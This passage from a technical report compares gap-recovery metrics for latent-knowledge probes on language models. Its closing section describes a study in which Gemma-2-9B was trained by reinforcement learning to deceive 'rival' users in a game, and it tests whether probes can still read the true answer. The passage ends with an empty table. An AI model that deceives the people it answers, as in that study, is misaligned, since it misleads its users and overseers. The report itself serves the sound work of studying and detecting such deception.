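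(S̄ − F̄) / (C̄ − F̄) = (D₁G₁ + … + DₖGₖ) / (D₁ + … + Dₖ)

where the bars mark averages. The overall figure is therefore a weighted average of the separate values, with the size of each gap as its weight. On the quirky datasets, squaring has a gap of 0.56 and capitals a gap of 0.04, so squaring counts 14 times as much. SciQ, with a gap of 0.08, has about 2% of the total weight. If a method's PGR dropped by 0.50 on squaring, its overall PGR would fall by about 0.07. The same drop on SciQ would lower it by only 0.01.

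The five arithmetic datasets carry about 70% of the weight, judging from the rounded values. Their gaps are wide partly because Bob's arithmetic rule pushes the floor below chance. The weights therefore depend on how the researchers designed Bob's errors, which has little to do with how important each dataset is for eliciting knowledge. Equal weights would better show how a probe does on a typical dataset.

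There is a statistical argument for favouring wide gaps, though. When the score errors and G are the same everywhere, the variance of G is proportional to 1 / D², so the most precise weighted average weights by D². That would give squaring 196 times the weight of capitals. Weighting by D is a compromise between this and equal weights.

Averaging first also gives all seven methods the same floor and ceiling, so ranking them by overall PGR is the same as ranking them by average AUROC.

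### Ways to deal with small gaps

Researchers can keep equal weights and still limit the damage from small gaps. Three common remedies are to exclude the datasets concerned, to clip G so that it stays between 0 and 1, and to report the median. The table shows what each would do to the quirky-model results, again calculated from the rounded PGRs:

| Method | Mean without capitals and authors | Mean after clipping | Median of all eleven |
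|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| LDA | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| CCS | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| CRC | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Excluding the two datasets gives averages close to the published ones, even though the nine remaining datasets now count equally. This is good evidence that the published ranking of the leading methods doesn't depend on the extra weight for arithmetic. Researchers could still choose which datasets to drop after seeing which ones lower their method's score. They can avoid this by fixing a rule in advance, based on the gap and its standard error. For example, with independent standard errors of 0.0126 and a G of 0.75, requiring a gap of at least 0.16 keeps the standard error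 of G at or below 0.10.

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, exclude results on a different basis, treating PGR as invalid when the weak model outperforms the strong ceiling. In those cases they print a dash and report only accuracy. This happened on two of four datasets when Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the supervisor scored 0.894 and the ceiling 0.891. Plain training on the weak labels gave 0.866. Their filtering method, which asks the weak supervisor each question in several wordings and trains the student only on the questions with the most consistent answers, gave 0.900. The formula would have given a PGR of 9.3 for plain training and −2.0 for filtering, ranking the less accurate student higher.

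A rule that checks only the sign of the gap accepts very small positive gaps. For the same pair of models on GSM8K, the floor was 0.116 and the ceiling 0.126. Plain training scored 0.092, for which Guo and Yang report a PGR of −2.432. On the standard GM8K test set of 1,319 problems, the gap of 0.010 would be smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.013 assuming independent errors. When Llama2-7B supervised Llama2-13B on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, plain training had a similar PGR of −2.250, even though the student's accuracy fell about five times as far below its supervisor's (11.8 points, compared with 2.4 on GSM8K).

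Clipping limits the influence of any one dataset, but it doesn't remove the noise. Difference-in-means moves into first place in the table because it gets a 1 on authors, while logistic regression on contrast pairs gets a 0. The gap on authors is negligible, yet that dataset alone creates a difference of 0.09 between their averages. Clipping also hides real failures. CCS's PGR of −6.68 on capitals implies an AUROC of roughly 0.62, far below the floor of 0.89, but clipping gives it the same value as a probe that matches the floor.

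Clipping also biases the average. Suppose a probe's true G is 0 and the gap is 0.04, with the same independent score errors as before. The measured values scatter around 0 with a standard error of about 0.45. Clipping raises the negative values to 0 and leaves most of the positive ones unchanged, so the average over many test sets is about 0.18. When the true G is near 1, clipping biases the average downward, because it lowers values above 1 and keeps those below.

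*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) does not clip PGR values above 100%. In a mathematics experiment with a floor of 11.4% and a ceiling of 19.6%, its best student scored 21.8%, for a PGR of 126.83%. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be on a test with 500 questions, where each additional correct answer by the student would raise PGR by about 2.4 percentage points. The student would then have solved 11 more problems than the ceiling model, and the standard error of PGR would be about 36 percentage points if the errors were independent. The result is also the highest of 20 combinations of threshold settings, so it probably benefited from luck. It is weak evidence that the student is more accurate than the ceiling model, but readers can see from the unclipped figure that it scored higher in this experiment.

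The median is the least sensitive of the three remedies to extreme values. It is the same whether CCS has a PGR of −14.59 or −1 on the authors dataset. The OpenAI team's best-known result, for the confidence term, is also a median over datasets. However, a median doesn't show how bad the worst results are, and with only eleven datasets it can depend heavily on one or two values near the middle. The 0.01 difference between the two leading methods in the table is far too small to rank them. If most datasets have small gaps, the median will be noisy too.

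Plain differences avoid the problem because they involve no division. With independent standard errors of 0.0126, the difference between a probe and its floor or ceiling has a standard error of 0.018, however small the gap is. When Le and colleagues tested on the dataset used for training, their ANCHOR method had an average shortfall from the ceiling of −0.11 points, meaning that its students scored slightly higher than the ceiling models. Readers can easily see that 0.11 points is negligible, but as a ratio it could look trivial or dramatic depending on the gap. However, plain differences don't show how much improvement was possible.

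*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* lists the weak floor and, where one exists, the strong ceiling next to its students' accuracies. When Gemma-2b supervised Llama2-70b on MATH, a set of competition problems, plain training on all the weak labels gave 10.0% accuracy, which is eight fewer correct answers out of 500 than the floor of 11.6%. The training questions for OlympicArena, a harder benchmark, came without solutions, so the researchers could not train a ceiling model on correct labels or compute PGR. The best student there scored 15.65%, which is 12 more correct answers out of 313 than the floor of 11.82%.

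## Comparing results across studies

Studies differ in how hard their questions are, how capable their models are and how often a guess is right. Gap recovery removes the effect of these differences to the extent that they shift the floor, the probe's score and the ceiling by the same amount, or scale them by the same factor.

### What normalising removes

Data from *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) show the benefit. The paper trains a "knowledge probe" to predict the correct option from a model's activations and compares the probe's accuracy with that of the model's own answers. The table shows four of the paper's benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the gap recovery of the model's own answers, with the accuracy of guessing as the floor and the probe's accuracy as the ceiling.

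| Benchmark | Options | Model (%) | Probe (%) | Difference | G for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 4 | 32.6 | 36.7 | 4.1 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 4 | 56.7 | 76.3 | 19.6 | 0.62 |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 3 | 59.9 | 89.2 | 29.3 | 0.48 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 3 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 |

Llama's answers express about the same share of what the probe can find on TruthfulQA and GSM8K. The difference in points between the probe and the answers is almost five times as large on TruthfulQA, but on GSM8K the probe is only 11.7 points better than guessing, which leaves little room for a difference.

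Comparing results across studies only works if the chance level is right. For about half of the questions in BBQ, the correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A classifier that always picks this option would be right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options. Using 50% as the chance level lowers G for BBQ-Age from 0.48 to 0.25.

Park, Pyun and Jo also consider accuracy inadequate for comparing benchmarks and models. They instead use agreement, the share of questions on which the probe and the model pick the same option, and Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much their probabilities for the options differ. They compare divergence only between benchmarks with the same number of options.

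Gap recovery doesn't measure how often a model and its probe agree. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 47.8% and its probe 50.3%, yet the two agreed on only 60.3% of the questions. The 2.5-point difference is a net figure, because each was right on some questions that the other got wrong. However, agreement still depends on difficulty. If a model and a probe are each right on 90.9% of the questions, as for Qwen on ARC-Challenge, they must agree on at least 81.8%. On very hard questions, they can disagree often just because both are guessing.

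### What normalising leaves in

The choice of formula alone can greatly change a result. Burns and colleagues published enough average accuracies to express their CCS result in several ways. Zero-shot prompting scored 62.8%, or 67.2% after they corrected for the model's preference for one answer. CCS scored 71.2% and the supervised probe scored 83.7%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
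| Recovered accuracy | 71.2 / 83.7 | 85% |
| Gap recovery from chance | 21.2 / 33.7 | 63% |
| Gap recovery from zero-shot | 8.4 / 20.9 | 40% |
| Gap recovery from corrected zero-shot | 4.0 / 16.5 | 24% |
| Relative gain over zero-shot | 8.4 / 62.8 | 13% |
| Relative gain over corrected zero-shot | 4.0 / 67.2 | 6% |

A paper could truthfully report any of these percentages. The first is high mainly because it includes the 50 points expected from guessing. The last two have no ceiling, so they don't measure how much of the available gap was recovered.

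Two studies that both use "zero-shot prompting" as the floor can differ in how they obtain the model's answers. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) compares supervised probes with a model's own answers about geometric relations. It uses inputs without content to estimate the model's preference for particular labels, then corrects for that preference. The correction narrows the difference between probe and model but does not close it. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) has models judge which of two texts is better, and runs every comparison in both orders so that a preference for the first position cancels out. Without such corrections, the floor would usually be lower, and the probe would get credit for removing a bias that a better prompt could also have removed.

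Results also depend on how answers are scored. Researchers can score the model's preference between answer labels, the probability of a label's first token, or the probability of the whole answer text. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) compares several of these scores with probes on Qwen3.5 models. Some label scores contained useful information that the full-text scores lacked. Probes did much better than the model's own preference, even when that preference was read at the best position. The choice of position therefore affects the size of the gap, but not the finding that probes do better.

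The same type of ceiling can also be more demanding in one study than in another. Supervised probes beat finetuned Gemma 2 models in the preference study, but finetuning beat supervised probes by ten points in the OpenAI experiments. Because a lower ceiling raises G, using finetuning as the ceiling would make G too generous in the preference study, while a supervised probe would be the more generous ceiling in the OpenAI experiments.

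Normalising can't correct for unrepresentative test data either. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual datasets may give overoptimistic results because they lack difficulties found in many real datasets. The floor, probe and ceiling scores all come from the same data, so a high G may not hold on other data.

### Recovered accuracy

Recovered accuracy comes from *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024), a report on the online forum LessWrong about whether a probe trained to tell true from false on one dataset works on others. The author trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, one for each combination of eight probe algorithms, 18 datasets and ten layers. Each probe was trained on 400 questions and tested on all 18 datasets, usually with 2,000 questions per dataset.

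To set the ceiling for a dataset, the author trained a probe on that dataset with every algorithm at every layer, picked the one with the highest validation accuracy, and took its accuracy on the test questions. If S is the accuracy of the probe under study and C is the ceiling, then

recovered accuracy = min(1, S / C)

The minimum caps a probe's score at 100%, even if the probe beats the ceiling. The best probe recovered 92.8% of the gap on average. It was a difference-in-means probe at layer 21, trained on questions about the topics of encyclopaedia entries. Of the probes from layer 13 onwards, 36% recovered more than 80%.

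A commenter objected that the measure might favour ineffective probes, because a random probe would recover 100%. The author replied that each dataset has a single ceiling, set by the best probe of any kind, so a random probe would probably do poorly. The objection would hold if the author had compared each algorithm only with itself, since a random probe does equally badly whichever dataset it "trains" on.

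The reply answers the objection as stated, but guessing still gets a lot of credit. On two-choice questions, a coin flip recovers 56% of the best probe's score when that score is 0.90 (0.50 / 0.90), and 83% when it is 0.60. Guessing would count as recovering more than 80% whenever the best probe scores below 0.625.

Recovered accuracy, r, can be converted to gap recovery above the chance level k if the ceiling is known:

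G = (rC − k) / (C − k)

With k at 0.5, this gives:

| Ceiling | Recovered accuracy of a coin flip | G when r is 92.8% | G when r is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 51% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 56% | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 71% | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 83% | 0.57 | −0.20 |

The best probe looks good at most of these ceilings. The 80% mark is much less informative because it could mean either more than half of the available gap or a result worse than guessing. In the comments, the author said the ceilings had seemed sensible but were not included in the report. The report gives only one ceiling, 99.3%, for statements that combine facts about two cities.

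The conversion is only approximate for the published average, because the 18 datasets have different ceilings and chance levels. Some questions have up to five options, so guesses are right less often. On four-option questions with a ceiling of 0.80, an r of 92.8% corresponds to a G of 0.90. For two datasets without groups of alternative answers, the cut-off between true and false was the one that gave the best accuracy, which can lift even a useless probe slightly above chance.

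The average also appears to include the dataset on which the best probe was trained. This hardly matters, since even if the probe recovered 100% there, its average on the other 17 would still be 92.4%. The way the probe was selected may matter more. The author picked it from about 1,500 candidates by comparing them on validation questions from the same 18 datasets, then reported its score on separate test questions. The probe was therefore not chosen for getting lucky on the test questions, but it may still suit these datasets unusually well.

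The calculation does not include prompting. The author notes that many of the probes did worse on TruthfulQA than a prompt that asked the model for calibrated answers. If that prompt were the floor and a supervised probe that outperformed it were the ceiling, those probes would have negative gap recovery.

### The relative hidden-knowledge gap

*Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, found that probes rank answers better than the model's output probabilities do, and reports an average relative gap of 40%. The formula for this percentage does not include a ceiling, and it uses a less familiar score.

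For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The score K is the share of pairs in which a given method rates the correct answer strictly higher, so ties count as failures. K resembles AUROC, but they compute it separately for each question and then average. The internal method is a linear probe. The three external methods are the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The relative gap is the percentage difference between the probe and the best external method:

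R = (K_internal − K_external) / K_external

One of the study's example questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight correct-incorrect pairs. The probability of generating the answer ranked three pairs correctly, for a K of 0.375. Asking the model to verify each answer ranked five correctly (0.625), and the probe ranked all eight correctly (1). R compares the probe with the better of the other two methods, so it is (1 − 0.625) / 0.625, or 60%. If the study had used only the probability of generating the answer, R for this question would be 167%.

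The questions covered spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model supplied its own candidate answers, and another language model marked them as right or wrong. When a model never produced the reference answer, which happened for 64% of the questions, the researchers added it. They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer, and made sure that no entity appeared in both the training and the test questions. The probe beat every external method by a statistically significant margin for all twelve combinations of model and relation.

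That is strong evidence for a difference, but R measures it on an unusual scale. The probe learned from correct labels, so many other studies would use its score as the ceiling. Here its score is the one under study, and the floor, K_external, is also the denominator. Because K cannot exceed 1, R cannot exceed (1 − K_external) / K_external. This limit is 25% if the best external method has a K of 0.80, and 150% if it has a K of 0.40.

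With perfect ranking as the ceiling, R can be converted to gap recovery:

G = R × K_external / (1 − K_external)

An R of 40% gives a G of 0.40 if K_external is 0.50, but a G of 0.93 if K_external is 0.70. Converting R to G can also change which model ranks first. If K_external were 0.80 for Llama and 0.45 for Gemma (invented values), their average R values of 14% and 57% would become G values of 0.56 and 0.47.

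A second experiment in the same study shows how much results depend on the score. Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose one of 1,000 answers the model had generated. They compared the accuracy of the probe's choices with that of the model's default answers and that of a perfect selector, which finds a correct answer whenever the sample contains one. The last column, calculated for this report, uses the default answer's accuracy as the floor and the perfect selector's as the ceiling.

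| Model | Relative gap in K | Relative gain in accuracy | Gap recovery in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14% | 14.9% | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 17.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57% | 4.4% | 0.04 |

Gemma has the largest gap in K but gains the least from using the probe to select answers. K depends on how the probe orders pairs throughout the list, whereas selection depends only on which answer it ranks first. The two measures also have different floors. Either can be useful, but a model's result on one does not predict its result on the other.

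Comparisons between models also need some care because the incorrect answers come from the model under test, so each model is tested on different ones. The average relative gap was 12.5% in a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, but the researchers generated only 200 answers per question to save computation, so it is unclear how much of the difference from the 7–9-billion-parameter models comes from the model and how much from the test.

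### A probe that recovers 97%

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) studies how the direction that represents a concept changes between a model's layers. The August 2026 revision also compares ways of finding that direction and concludes that an unsupervised probe recovers roughly 97% of what a supervised one achieves.

The comparison covers six models and 17 concepts, such as sarcasm, urgency and deception, giving 102 combinations. For each, Henry fitted a difference-in-means probe and a logistic-regression probe on the same 400 passages at the same layer, then tested both on 100 others. The passages came in closely matched pairs, and both members of a pair always went into the same set, because a near-copy in the training data could have influenced a probe's result on a test passage.

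The average AUROC was 0.965 for difference-in-means and 0.998 for logistic regression. The paper doesn't spell out the calculation behind the 97%, but the plain ratio fits:

0.965 / 0.998 = 0.967

Subtracting the chance level of 0.5 gives a lower figure:

(0.965 − 0.5) / (0.998 − 0.5) = 0.465 / 0.498 = 0.934

The 97% appears to include credit for chance, since a random ranking would recover 50% on the same scale. The difference between 97% and 93% is modest because the scores are so high, but both percentages understate how much the probes' error rates differ. Difference-in-means puts 3.5% of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order, compared with 0.2% for logistic regression.

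"Unsupervised" is also misleading here. A difference-in-means probe requires labels showing which passages express the concept, so Mallen and colleagues and the LessWrong report both class it as supervised. The paper also tests a method that needs less information. This method is closely related to CRC and uses labels only to fix the sign of its direction. On average, it scored 0.0071 below difference-in-means at one of the two layers tested and 0.0045 below at the other. The claim of a small average loss may therefore hold without labels for individual passages, although someone still has to construct the matched pairs.

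The average combines concepts with very different results. In 54 of the 102 combinations, difference-in-means reached 0.99, and logistic regression added only 0.002. In the 22 combinations where difference-in-means scored below 0.95, logistic regression added 0.119. For deception, difference-in-means averaged 0.880 and logistic regression 0.976, so difference-in-means recovered 90% of logistic regression's score by the plain ratio and 80% when both are measured above chance. A study with more concepts like deception would have a lower headline figure for the same two methods. Henry suspects that the deception labels may be faulty, because even logistic regression did unusually badly on them.

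The test may also be too easy to measure the ceiling well. Logistic regression had a perfect AUROC in 67% of the combinations. When both methods score close to 1, the test can't show which would do better on harder passages.

### The headline figures side by side

The table lists these results alongside earlier ones from weak-to-strong training, easy-to-hard transfer and quirky models. "Chance included" means the formula does not subtract a floor.

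| Study and headline | Floor | Ceiling | Score | Change from training to test | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team, PGR of nearly 80% | Weak supervisor | Strong model finetuned on correct labels | Accuracy | None, but training labels contain errors | Median of separate PGRs |
| Mallen and colleagues, PGR of 75% | Probe trained on Bob's labels | Probe trained on correct labels for Alice | AUROC | Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions | Scores first |
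| Hase and colleagues, SGR of 70–100% | Zero-shot prompt | Same method trained on hard examples | Accuracy | Easy to hard questions | Range across datasets |
| *How well do truth probes generalise?*, recovered accuracy of 92.8% | Chance included | Best probe trained on the test dataset | Accuracy | Mostly new datasets | Clipped ratios |
| Gekhman and colleagues, relative gap of 40% | Best external method | None | K | New facts, same relations | Ratios |
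| Henry, 97% | Chance included | Logistic regression | AUROC | None | Scores first |

None of these headline figures can be compared with one another as published. Even the two PGRs, which use the same formula, have different floors, ceilings and training data.

SGR and the quirky-model PGR look more similar, since both involve a change from easy to hard questions. But a probe can get a positive PGR by doing better than false labels and still do worse than a good prompt. A fair comparison would need the same type of score and either a zero-shot floor for the quirky models or a floor of systematically wrong labels in Hase and colleagues' experiments.

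The 97% and the quirky-model result are the easiest to compare, because both studies use AUROC, average the scores before dividing and use a supervised probe as the ceiling. Both also tested difference-in-means, which had an AUROC of about 0.76 in the quirky models, where the ceiling was 0.87. Measured from chance, it recovered 0.26 / 0.37, or 70%, compared with 93% in Henry's experiment. A lower figure is expected for the quirky models, since only that probe was tested across a change in prompts and difficulty. But the models, tasks and ceilings also differ, so the 23-point difference doesn't measure the effect of that change.

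The LessWrong result is only loosely comparable. Its best probe also used difference-in-means and, assuming ceilings between 0.70 and 0.90, recovered 75–84% of the ceiling's above-chance accuracy. However, the ceilings are mostly unknown, the score is accuracy instead of AUROC, and the result is for the best of about 1,500 probes rather than the average for one method.

The 40% isn't comparable to the other values because a higher R means that the model expresses less of what the probe finds, whereas a higher value in the other rows means that a method comes closer to its ceiling. A reader who had the average K for the probe and each external method could compute how much of the gap between chance and the probe each external method recovers. That would at least turn R into a share of what the probe can find, like the last column of the Llama table.

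### What a paper needs to publish

The most important numbers for comparing studies are the raw scores for the floor, the probe and the ceiling on each dataset and model. Burns and colleagues never reported gap recovery for CCS, but their four average accuracies were enough to calculate six versions of it. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* compares zero-shot prompting, unsupervised probes and supervised probes, so its scores can also serve as the floor, the probe score and the ceiling, respectively.

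Scores rounded to two decimal places aren't always precise enough to calculate G. If a paper reports a floor of 0.89, a probe score of 0.92 and a ceiling of 0.93, the printed figures give a G of 0.75, but the unrounded scores could give anything from about 0.5 to 1.0. Reporting a third and fourth decimal place would narrow this range with no extra work.

A file with the outputs for every test question is even more useful than averages. It should contain each question's correct answer and the scores from the prompt, the probe and the ceiling model. Other researchers can then switch between accuracy and AUROC, measure agreement, choose their own averaging rule and run a paired bootstrap, none of which they can do with averages alone.

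Readers also need to know how the authors obtained each score:

- For a prompting floor, the paper should give the exact prompt, the way of scoring answers and any correction for label or position bias.
- For the ceiling, it should give the number and source of the training labels, the layer and the way the authors chose it.
- For the probe, it should say how many algorithms, layers and settings the authors tried, and whether they used test data to choose between them or to fix the sign.
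- For the percentage itself, it should give the formula, the chance level for each dataset, any clipping and the order of averaging and dividing.

These details matter even when two studies use the same dataset. For example, the ICM paper and the paper by Shrivastava and colleagues report different zero-shot scores for Gender.

Studies should report scores at several training sizes so that readers can see whether a ceiling has levelled off. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) trains its probes on 1,800 examples throughout, which makes its experiments comparable with one another. Doubling or quadrupling that number improved scores slightly on familiar data and less consistently on new data. The probes in the LessWrong report had only 400 examples, so their ceilings may have had more room to rise.

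Training sets of the same size can also work better for some models than for others. Henry split the passage pairs for each concept in half and computed a difference-in-means direction from each half. For seven models, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means identical. For Gemma-2-2b it was 0.76, and Henry estimates that this model would need roughly 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for equally stable directions. A low G for Gemma in a study with 250 pairs per concept could therefore reflect too little data. Comparing the two halves needs no extra labels, so researchers could easily report this check with their results.

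*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* reports the difference between probes and the model's own answers with bootstrap intervals and paired tests, and it measures how probe accuracy depends on the number of labelled examples. It also trains probes on random labels. If such a probe scores well, the method can pick up patterns unrelated to the answers, and the real probe's score should be judged against a correspondingly higher baseline.

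Finally, authors should list the ID numbers of the examples used for training and testing, so that others can repeat a run on the same examples. The software in Henry's comparison selected different passage pairs each time it ran and did not save a way to repeat the selection. Anyone can recalculate the averages from the published outputs, but a new run would use other pairs and give slightly different scores.

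## What high gap recovery shows about a model's knowledge

A paper can publish all its scores and settings and still leave open what its probe has found. Someone who reads that a probe has a high G might conclude any of the following:

- The probe predicts the correct labels on the test data.
- The model represents which answers are true.
- The probe will also identify true answers where nobody can check them.

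Gap recovery measures only how well a probe predicts labels on questions whose answers the researchers know. Suppose a probe has a G of 0.9 on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". Its direction may represent truth, or it may represent how often the two names appear together in text, which could predict most of the labels equally well. In the second case, the probe could misclassify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, because the two names often appear together.

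### Probes that learn the task themselves

A supervised probe can score well by learning the task from its training labels, even if the model has not computed the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. They also created a control task that assigns each word in the vocabulary one random part of speech, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. ELMo's representations should not encode these random labels, so a probe has to recognise individual words and memorise their labels.

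Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large network also learned most of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the network to ten hidden units lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and raised selectivity by 12.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably raise selectivity.

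Memorisation can make gap recovery (G) too high or too low. Suppose that without memorisation the floor is 0.70, the probe scores 0.80 and the ceiling is 0.90, so G is 0.50. If memorised labels add 0.05 to both the probe and the ceiling, G rises to 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60. If they add 0.05 only to the ceiling, G falls to 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40. G is more likely to fall when the probe is unsupervised, because such a probe has no labels to memorise.

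Memorisation only helps a probe when the test set shares something with the training set. In the part-of-speech task, the same words appear in both. In a truth dataset, the same cities or authors could appear in both. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this risk by keeping the entities in their training questions out of the test set. A control task for a truth probe could give each city a random label and apply it to every statement about that city.

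A control has to test for the specific shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies activations from a model's written reasoning into a run without that reasoning, and trains probes to predict which activations lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

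In some settings, control probes learn nothing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes a parity task, in which the model tracks whether a count is odd or even. Control probes trained on shuffled labels had average accuracies between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997, a difference too large for memorisation to explain.

A high control score is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that gets its labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This gap made it the least selective method compared, although another test in the paper had found the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task comes entirely from the probe. If that were true, the probe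 should learn random labels equally well from any activations.

Hewitt and Liang's results also cast doubt on that assumption. Their linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second, perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning about memorisation, but it doesn't measure exactly how much the probe contributed. It also doesn't show which feature of the activations a probe has found.

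### Features that compete with truth

CCS has no labels to memorise, but its training objective fits many features besides truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this with a simple construction. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h incurs neither penalty:

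- The consistency penalty is (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0.
- The confidence penalty is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of the two values is always 0.

The probe's final answer, the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, is h. A probe that counts letters can therefore satisfy CCS just as well as a perfect truth probe can.

A second theorem shows that any CCS probe can be converted into one that gives any other classification of the questions and has the same loss. The conversion replaces both of the probe's outputs, p, with 1 − p wherever the two classifications disagree. The loss stays the same provided the confidence penalty treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike, as in the corrected version that Farquhar and colleagues use.

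The theorems don't show that a linear probe can compute every such property, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, some of them with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to prompts containing film reviews. The unsupervised probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes perfectly separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts. Others did not, although the CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights.

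A more realistic experiment used encyclopaedia entries and a character called Alice. Every prompt described her general outlook in the same words, without giving her answer to the question. On entries about companies, where her view differed from the correct answer, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her view. The probes did fairly well on the other entries, so an average over all topics could hide the failure if few entries are about companies.

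Gap recovery would have revealed the failure with "Banana" and "Shed". Farquhar and colleagues used random probes as the floor and logistic regression as the ceiling, so a probe with 50% accuracy would have a G of about 0. The failure is obvious because the added words are unrelated to the correct answers, but in ordinary data a competing feature may agree with the truth most of the time.

Suppose every prompt includes an expert's opinion, and the expert is right on 92% of the test questions. With a floor of 0.70 and a ceiling of 0.95, a probe that always follows the expert has a G of (0.92 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.88. A probe that tracks the truth but makes random errors on 8% of the questions has the same G. But on the questions the expert gets wrong, the first probe is always wrong and the second is right about 92% of the time. Researchers can tell the two probes apart by scoring those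 questions separately, as Mallen and colleagues did for questions on which Alice and Bob disagree.

An unsupervised method can also miss a feature that is easy to detect. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* demonstrates this with an arbitrary preference for poems about the sun. The researchers generated pairs of poems in which only one used the word "sun", and labelled that one as better. They then asked Llama 70B which poem was better, without mentioning the sun. ICM, the paper's labelling method, did no better than random guessing.

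The paper's task was designed to be impossible for unsupervised elicitation, so the result isn't surprising. Llama can presumably represent whether a poem contains the word "sun", but nothing in the task connects that word with quality. A supervised probe could probably learn the preference from labelled pairs and set a high ceiling, which would show that the labels are predictable from the activations, but not that the model ever considered those poems better. Likewise, the unsupervised method's low score wouldn't show that the model lacks the relevant information.

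### A truth probe that fails while the truth stays readable

Labels don't solve the problem if two features agree on every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) studies such a case with a simple game. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be either an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial.

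On ally trials, the answer the game calls for is the true bit, so a probe trained on these trials would receive the same labels whether it was meant to detect the truth or the required answer. On rival trials, the required answer is the opposite of the true bit, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the true bit has an AUROC of 1 − a for the required answer.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it gave rivals the false answer on every evaluated trial. Last-layer probes trained on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first score, though far below chance, does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

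The mixed training set contained labelled rival trials and about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two features. But a linear probe could still extract the true bit, so low gap recovery on a new kind of prompt is weak evidence that the model has lost the information. The quirky models also support this, since a probe trained on correct labels from Bob's prompts had a PGR of 0.984.

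An experiment with Llama 3.1 8B shows how little a good score on familiar data can reveal. Jayabahu told the model to deceive rivals, using several different prompts, and compared two probes on one of them. The first probe had trained on ally trials with that prompt, and the second on ally trials with another prompt. The last two columns are calculated with an AUROC of 0.5 as the floor and 1 as the ceiling:

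| Probe | Accuracy on ally trials | AUROC on rival trials | G on ally trials | G on rival trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
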